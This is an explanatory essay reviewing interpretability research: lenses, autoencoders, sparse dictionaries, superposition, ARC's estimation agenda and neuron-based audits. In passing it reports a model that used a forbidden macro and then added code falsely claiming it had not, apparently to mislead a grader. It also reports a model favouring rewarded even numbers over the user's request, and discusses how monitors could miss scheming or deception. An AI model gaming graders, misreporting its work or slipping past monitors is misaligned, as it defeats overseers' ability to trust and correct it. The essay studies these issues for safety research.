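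$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{i \le k}\; \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $y_k$ is the final stream at position $k$, where $k$ is $i$ or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single prompt and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output particular words. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding.

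For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each word a direction in the activations. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On a set of 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens had therefore found intermediate steps that the model used, at least in those cases.

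The paper also reports a much smaller percentage, which is easy to misread. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 about a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts to get a vector for the concept. They then approximated this vector with a sum of 16 of the lens's word directions, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

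Variance here is roughly squared length. If a vector is split into two perpendicular parts, a part with 6.5% of the squared length is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The percentage measures how much of one concept's vector lies along a few word directions. It does not measure how much of the model's computation the lens explains, or how much of its performance a model could keep with only those directions.

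That small part strongly affected what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the word-related parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

But the remainder also carries information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently has information about the language that does not depend on the swapped directions.

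This is a serious limitation for studying grammar. In a separate analysis with sparse autoencoders, the features outside the lens's word directions were mostly low-level, including many for syntax. A model might use the plural subject "keys" to choose "are" without the word "plural" appearing in the lens's list. The lens could still show that "are" was becoming likely, but not how the model computed subject-verb agreement.

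The list can be hard to interpret even for more abstract reasoning. It gives single tokens, so "prompt injection" (text that sneaks instructions to a model) appears as two words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and the researchers cannot make sense of some lists. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the set of activations one can build from a few of the lens's directions is only meant to approximate the space in which the model reasons.

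Some of this may improve. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and largely discards groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

### A readable sentence is not a mechanism

A natural language autoencoder describes the information present at one point in a model, but cannot currently show how the model computed it. For example, a description at "cabinet" could accurately state that the sentence has a plural subject and needs a plural verb, without identifying the attention head that moved this information from "keys" or the neurons that used it to make "are" more likely.

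Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this gap when they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the calculator. To check, the researchers traced how sparse autoencoder features affected one another and the output. The trace supported the explanation, but this check required a tool that decomposes the model.

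*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes an extension that would put the change between two layers into words, and so describe a computation instead of its result. Even if the extension works, people will need to test whether its descriptions match what the layers do.

The interpreter's descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme are more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

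A researcher can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but has no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite an instruction not to, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader. That interpretation fits what the model did, but the verbalizer is a capable language model and could have inferred a plausible motive that the activation did not contain.

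Interventions can help with this problem. In a simpler setting, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions offered a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often. This is evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice, though the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour on the public version of the model.

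Compute also limits these tools. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, which makes it much better suited to routine monitoring, but it produces a list of words without showing how they fit together.

### What a proxy task might miss

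Researchers who aim for a more complete understanding worry that people who look only for what they expect will miss what is really there, as in Olah's dog-head example. The DeepMind team recognises a related danger in its own method. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception completely.

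*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat simpler ones on a measurable task, the whole field could end up keeping whatever research passes that test, whether or not it helps anyone understand models better. It judges natural language autoencoders a failure for both understanding and practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer can invent the reasoning that people want to monitor. The criticism about tracing is correct, but calling them a failure in practice is too harsh, because they led researchers to the faulty training data and improved the agent's results in the audit.

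A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair argument against demanding a practical payoff from every project, but it is less useful for deciding which of today's unproven projects might prove as important as Newton's.

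Advocates of the pragmatic approach reply that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The DeepMind team also tells researchers to keep checking for ways that success on a task could fail to reflect progress toward the real goal, and to replace the task when that happens. Some of the tools are useful because researchers don't need to start with a question. Probably no one would have thought to ask whether an English-speaking user's "real" language was Russian before the descriptions suggested it.

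Researchers could still miss important problems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the representations the lens reads. A monitor that relies on the lens would then miss it.

The DeepMind team can accept this because it isn't trying to prove that a model is safe. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the team wants enough evidence to tell whether it was scheming or confused. A few well-tested findings may answer that question for a particular incident, but finding no evidence of scheming would not show that the model wasn't scheming.

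## The case that a full description is out of reach or would not amount to understanding

Some critics doubt that anyone will ever have a full account of a large language model, though their reasons don't all support the same conclusion. One reason is that a model might be too big for any description a person could grasp. Another is that researchers might have a very detailed description and still be unable to predict what the model will do next.

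### Whether a short description exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott begin *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) by comparing the size of a model with the size of the explanation people want. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation people can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, somebody could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

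Skeptics expect a summary of a model to leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity handles those cases, and they are often where the risks arise.

This argument is convincing against a complete explanation one paragraph long, but few supporters of the ambitious view want one. People could look things up in Olah's orderly database of features, for instance, without having to hold it all in mind.

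The length of something's shortest description is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, discusses AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to specify all its weights, because it used no human games. That description is very short but explains almost nothing about how AlphaZero chooses a move. By contrast, a long string of random digits can't be reproduced from anything much shorter than itself, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it.

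A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, so any description that reproduces what it learned has to include too many facts about the world to fit on a page. A description of how the model retrieves and combines those facts could be much shorter, though nobody knows by how much.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons. That may be a good place to start, but their argument doesn't show that the individual parts are beyond understanding.

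Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers described a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task, and the neurons it found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this before Anthropic used such tools to build production monitors, and failures like these are stronger evidence about particular methods than about what is possible.

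One suggested reason sparse autoencoders have struggled is that networks spread some concepts too widely. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that although making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, those neurons generally represent related concepts, so information can be spread out and still be readable.

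### Knowing where a concept is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI who has also put his doubts to a prediction market, has praised Olah's work but objects to what researchers count as success. He thinks that finding where a concept is located inside a model falls short of predicting what the model will think.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda, 2023) discusses a neuron that Nanda and others had found to fire on French text. Labelling it a "French neuron" may not explain it, because it might be doing something inexplicable that the model needs only in French. Models have several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. Suppose someone used the label to guess the neuron's activation on each input, then subtracted the guess from the true value. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, the sceptics in the discussion, expected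 the difference to contain much of what makes the neuron useful. Nanda agreed that its role was probably more complicated than detecting French.

Researchers can meet part of Yudkowsky's demand by testing whether a neuron's label predicts when it fires, as Tigges and colleagues did. But such a test falls far short of predicting how the whole model behaves. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, points out that anyone can generate maths problems from a simple distribution, give them to GPT-5.6 and measure how many it solves. Nobody can work out that rate by analysing how GPT-5.6 works.

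*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a reason to think this will never change much. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is, in general, to run it in the exact environment of interest. If so, even a perfect description would not make prediction more efficient. No one has established this for language models, though, and the essay says only that it is plausible. It also allows that coarser models might make reliable predictions of limited scope. Those may be enough, since a safety team might only need to know how often a model lies, and averages can be easy to predict even when individual cases are not.

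Yudkowsky's criterion is useful because a list of labels can't satisfy it. Researchers have not met it for any large model, but that doesn't show that meeting it is impossible.

### Writing the program by hand

Nobody can write by hand a program that does what a large language model does. Some people who share Yudkowsky's view take this as proof that we have almost no idea how these models work. Writing such a program is an attractive test because it would be hard to pass without understanding the model. Programmers tried for decades to write down rules for using language. If researchers had recovered the rules from a model, programmers could use them to write the program.

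One reply is that people often know a lot about things they can't build. Somebody can know a video game well, and even edit its saved files, without being able to recreate it. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about brains but can't make one. So failing the test shows that our knowledge is incomplete, not that it is close to zero.

The words "by hand" are also a problem. If a complete account ran to millions of entries, nobody would have time to type it out, even if each entry were easy to understand. It would be fairer to build a replacement automatically from the description and test how well it works. Researchers can already try this on small parts, as Olah and colleagues did successfully with curve detectors.

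The usual description of induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, is incomplete. Greenblatt and Shlegeris considered replacing the heads with a few lines of Python that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They estimated that the code would recover only 10–20% of what is lost when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages. Nanda thinks this simple rule leaves out many variants of induction, such as matching a longer stretch of text. Adding those variants to the code would be ordinary research, and the hand-coding test gives no reason to think it must fail.

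### The last few percent

Greenblatt's main objection concerns what a nearly complete explanation would still leave out. Researchers often grade an explanation by loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. They replace part of the model with what the explanation claims it does, then calculate

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_E}{L_0 - L_M}$$

where $L_M$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_E$ is the loss with the explanation swapped in, and $L_0$ is the loss of a crude baseline. For a whole model, the baseline might guess each token from how common it is, or from the token just before it.

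This baseline is so poor that even a weak model closes most of the gap between it and a strong model. In a hypothetical case where the baseline's loss is 7, the weak model's is 2.1 and the strong model's is 2, an explanation that covers only what the weak model can do would score (7 − 2.1)/(7 − 2), or 98%.

Greenblatt estimated that recovering less than about 98% of the loss would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the figure. An explanation that recovered 90% might then cover only abilities that nobody was worried about. He put the threshold for large models at about 99%. He would also prefer to convert loss into the amount of training compute a model would need to perform as well as the explanation. On that scale, a small gap in loss can represent a very large gap in ability.

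Explanations of single components were far from complete in 2023. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of repeating a word already in the text. Restricting the head to that behavior kept 77% of its effect on loss, and restricting it to a more specific explanation kept 30–40%.

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling. He said he would be notably less optimistic if he were convinced that researchers needed 99%, because he expected models to consist of many boring rules of thumb that interact in odd ways. But he thought that most of GPT-4's safety-relevant advantage came from a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 goes wrong, and that researchers could concentrate on those. He also attributed some of the lost performance to the test, because replacing one component can push the rest of the model outside its normal range. The sceptics saw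 no reason to blame the test when the explanation itself might be wrong.

One could test Nanda's first reply on tasks where the two models perform very differently. By the sceptics' figures, GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 20%, so an explanation that reached 40% would be impressive. The sceptics expected this to be about as hard as recovering 98% on ordinary text, because solving such problems uses so much of the model.

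The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows that a full account would take a very large amount of work, not that it is impossible. It also matters less for some pragmatic work. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accepted that finding strong evidence of deception could be much easier than ruling deception out.

The best reason to doubt that a complete description would amount to understanding is that it might not let researchers rule out scheming. Suppose they explained 100% of a model by turning it into a huge program in which a person could understand every variable. Unless the program happened to be very cleanly organised, it might still scheme through interactions between its parts that nobody foresaw. Someone could then understand every line without understanding the program as a whole, and better coverage would not fix this.

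### Explanations for an algorithm to read

ARC agrees that people probably can't understand a large network completely, so its *Competing with sampling* drops the requirement that people be able to read the explanation. The explanation can be in a formal language and as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network will behave.

For example, suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. Finding the overall rate by testing random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> tries. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the algorithm can estimate each rate separately and multiply them, which takes about three million tries in total.

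ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists. More exactly, for any type of network $M$ there should be an estimator $G$ that does at least as well as testing $n$ random inputs, in about the same time:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)])^2\right] \le \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\operatorname{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\right]$$

Here $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen context. The right-hand side is the average squared error from testing. The explanation given to $G$ may be at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of parameters. Without the context, the explanation could just contain the answer.

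$G$ must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, its estimates may never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. Extrapolating from this sample would suggest that it always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimator would account for only those hundred cases and leave its estimate for the other inputs unchanged until something in the network's structure justified revising it.

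ARC's estimators treat the parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a connection, much as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros without being able to prove it. ARC does not require proof, because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including ways that never matter.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores such explanations on a small circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, brings the total down to about 107 bits, including one bit for the observation itself. The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and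 leaves no surprise.

By this measure, a table of the facts a network has memorised is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. That answers the argument from incompressibility, since the explanation no longer has to be short. ARC still requires explanations to predict, and it also can't ignore unusual cases, because it wants to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. ARC is betting that explanations can be extracted, whether or not people can understand them. Christiano, its executive director, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, but more likely than not that finding one would be much harder than training the network was.

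The results so far are for simple cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform random sampling on wide networks with random weights, so running a network is not always the most efficient way to predict its average output. But random weights contain none of the structure that training produces. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure, and calls continued failure to do so "a huge red flag".

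The same article describes an obstacle closer to real impossibility than any the critics raise. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. Nothing suggests that ordinary training does this, but ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

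A commenter on Hilton's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* doubted that assumptions about independence are the right foundation for ARC's agenda. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules), and noted that ARC had not even proposed assumptions that would suit a network that generates the texture of a cat's fur. Hilton said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and that his reply did not fully rebut it. The commenter did agree with Hilton that people are unlikely to find an easy explanation of how AI systems work inside.

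ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding explanations is a relatively unambitious goal, so if it proves intractable, that would be an important obstacle for interpretability in general. This seems right for complete explanations, since a complete explanation that people can read has to meet an extra condition, but partial explanations might still be within reach. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

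## Whether networks contain units that people can read

ARC doesn't need readable parts, because an algorithm would use its explanations. Explaining a model to people requires identifying its parts, and researchers' first disagreement is about what those parts are. After 2023, many researchers looked for them in the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. In late 2026, Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

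### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition was the main reason for giving up on neurons, and a very small example shows how it would work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a word is plural, whether it is French and whether it belongs to a question. If each property gets its own number, there is no room for the third. The network could instead give each property a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

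$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The network records a property by adding that property's direction to the activation, and reads it back by taking the dot product of the activation with the same direction. For a word that is plural but has neither of the other two properties, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The last two should be zero, and their difference from zero is called interference. Here, a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the interference, so it does no harm.

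The readings become inaccurate when a word has more than one of the properties. For a plural French word, they are ½ for plural, ½ for French and −1 for question, so the network detects the word's two properties at only half their strength. If the word is also part of a question, the three directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a word with none of the properties.

The benefit of overlapping therefore depends on how rare the properties are. If each occurs independently in 1% of words, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of words, whereas a network that dropped the third property would miss it in 1%. If each occurs in half of all words, two or more occur together half the time, and by this rough count overlapping is no better than dropping one. In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks overlapped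 features that were rare enough.

Interference is much weaker in a large model. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a dot product of about 0.009 instead of ½. A hundred other active features would usually change a reading by only about 0.09.

If the two numbers in the example are the activations of two neurons, both neurons look polysemantic. The first responds to all three properties, and the second responds to French and to questions with opposite signs. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and two perpendicular features, with each feature at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

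### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its entries

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions from activations alone. In the original design, it computes

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, a direction of length 1, and $f_i$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries or using them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

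The second term is necessary because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can describe the same activation in many ways. The three directions above add up to zero, so (1, 0) can be described as "plural at strength 1" or as "plural at 1.5, French at 0.5, question at 0.5". The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first description and 2.5$\lambda$ for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first. That is the right choice if the properties seldom occur together, but if the word really was a French plural in a question, the description omits two of its properties. Because the method assumes sparsity, its results can't be evidence that the model is sparse.

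The penalty distorts results even when the dictionary is exactly right. For the activation (1, 0), the strength $f$ of the "plural" entry that minimises $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the autoencoder gives the entry a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries instead of penalising their sum.

An autoencoder can also add entries for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents "plural" and "tool" as two perpendicular directions, both active at strength 1 for words like "keys" and "hammers". Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2$\lambda$. A single "plural tool" entry, pointing diagonally between them, needs a strength of √2 and incurs only about 1.41$\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors adding that entry if the autoencoder has room to spare, even if no later part of the model treats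 plural tools as a distinct category.

### Whose features they are

Larger dictionaries do split features in practice. Bricken and colleagues found a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, which split into three more specialised entries when they enlarged the dictionary. This is a problem for a researcher who wants a list of the model's own parts, because the loss function doesn't determine how large the dictionary should be.

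Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights, had only about 30% of their features in common. Some of this difference could arise because a layer has far more features than the dictionary has entries, so each run finds a different set of real ones. In that case, no single dictionary is complete, but its entries may still be genuine. The differences cast more doubt on whether one training run could produce the finite checklist of features that Olah hoped for.

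The dictionary also leaves out information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a model's residual stream would usually make its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was for a single layer, and studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several. It relied on extrapolated scaling curves, and Nanda replied that finding the right curve is difficult, so the exact factor is uncertain.

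Engels and two co-authors found in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of the dictionary's error from the original activation. Random noise, which researchers might reasonably ignore, could not be predicted this way, so a dictionary of separate directions seems to miss something systematic. The missing part might be more features of the same kind, which a larger dictionary would capture, or something that doesn't consist of single directions.

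*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in 2025 on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained features that looked interpretable. The structure in these features comes from the text. A random network still turns the word "keys" into a different activation from "cabinet", so an autoencoder can find an entry that fires on "keys" and that a person can easily label.

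Some features in trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but Heap's result means that a high average readability score can't distinguish them from features that don't. A feature for "plural subject whose verb has not come yet" would be more impressive than one for "keys", because the network would have to compute more than which word is present.

### Several explanations for one network

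The name "dead salmon" comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

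*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects large compared with chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network.

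The simplest safeguard is to run every analysis twice, once on the trained model and once on a copy with random weights. For probes, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and substantially shrinks many of the remaining effects. Other controls are narrower. For instance, randomising a single block can show whether a result depends on what that block learned.

Controls like these can show that a finding depends on training, but they can't rule out other explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. Explanations of networks are often not identifiable, for two reasons.

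Different explanations of a model's behavior can pass the same test for two reasons. The first is that the test has too few examples. If a researcher uses only sentences like "The keys to the cabinets", the model will choose "are" whether it makes the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. Adding "The keys to the cabinet" separates the two. The second reason is redundancy, which more sentences will not fix. Suppose two attention heads each carry the number of "keys" to the verb, and either one is enough. A researcher who keeps only the first head finds that the model still chooses "are" and concludes that this head is the mechanism. A colleague who keeps only the second head concludes the same about that one. Both are wrong about the intact model, but to discover this they would have to remove each head separately and then both together. In a model with thousands of components,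 there are too many combinations to try them all.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and also found explanations for random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should stop looking for the one true algorithm. It recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated range of questions, and reporting how uncertain it is.

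This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may differ on the next input. It matters less for the claim that people can understand models, because two descriptions that fit equally well may just be the same facts in different coordinates. The toy results also don't show how many incompatible explanations would remain after richer tests on a large trained model.

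A clear advantage of neurons is that researchers can find them without training a second network, so they don't vary with the random starting weights of an autoencoder. They are also not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the coordinates before that function is applied would generally change the result, whereas the residual stream can be rotated freely. The list of neurons is therefore a fact about the model, but a researcher's description of each one is open to the same doubts as any other explanation.

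### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But this commercial interest doesn't obviously give Goodfire a reason to prefer neurons to sparse autoencoders. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, credits his team with having disentangled superposition, and Cammarata now says superposition was largely a misreading.

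Cammarata begins with the evidence that first persuaded the field, some of which he helped produce. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata has also revised his interpretation of the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. In that circuit, a car detector in one layer appeared to spread out over a set of dog neurons in the next. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, to be recovered later. This would require a later neuron to read the combination, as the dot products do in the two-dimensional example. Cammarata now reports that none does, and says that to his knowledge nobody has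 published a second circuit of this kind.

He also experimented with new versions of InceptionV1. When he first studied the original, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret, and the network stays broadly readable when he varies its size 300-fold. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, neither result should have occurred.

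That is good evidence about one family of image classifiers, but the result differs for AlexNet, an older network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and finds that the neurons explain the network less completely and are harder to interpret. AlexNet has only eight layers, so Cammarata's explanation, that deep layers used to learn badly, doesn't obviously account for this.

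For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things, and that another 7% or so do two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. When he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were relatively small. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

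Cammarata's 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic, and its weaker activations include voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. These could count as one loosely defined job, or as several under a stricter standard. Some of the neuron's other activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which an automated tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata himself says people should not put much weight on a single score for cleanliness.

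### Testing the neurons of one model

Other researchers had returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the research group Transluce, reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. Their result removes one practical reason for using a dictionary, that a circuit made of neurons would be too big to study. But even in a small circuit, some neurons may not have a single describable role. In November, Tigges and colleagues set out to test whether neurons have such roles.

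The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single larger one. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, and a shared expert also processes every token. The experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons at each layer.

The first test switched off all but the strongest 320 of these, or about 7.8%, for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its extreme activations, which Tigges and colleagues put above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, and if they carried much of the computation, a label for the strong ones would be of little use. However, a model can lose real ability even when its loss rises only slightly, for the reasons Greenblatt gave.

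inneratom-ai points out that the figure leaves out the shared expert, which the test did not touch. Once its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all of them together brings this down to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than the headline suggests.

In the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the times it fired into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, and the rest had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

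One neuron usually responds to text about Colorado but occasionally to text about tornadoes. Someone who read only its typical passages would label it "Colorado" and be right nearly every time. That label is good enough for most research. But someone checking that a model never does something dangerous would worry about such exceptions, because they are easy to miss in a sample of ordinary text.

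Any result of this kind needs a comparison with random directions in the same space, and Tigges and colleagues include these baselines. If random directions were just as sparse and as easy to describe, the tests would not reveal anything specific to neurons. Neurons that did better would be worth singling out over random directions, though some other set of directions that nobody had tried might be better still.

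The third test used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. For a neuron that fires on mentions of Colorado, even "place names in the western United States" would do well as a description, because random text rarely mentions such places. The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that make it fire and 95% of those that don't. Among a thousand passages, the judge will flag about 50 that don't make the neuron fire and at most one that does.

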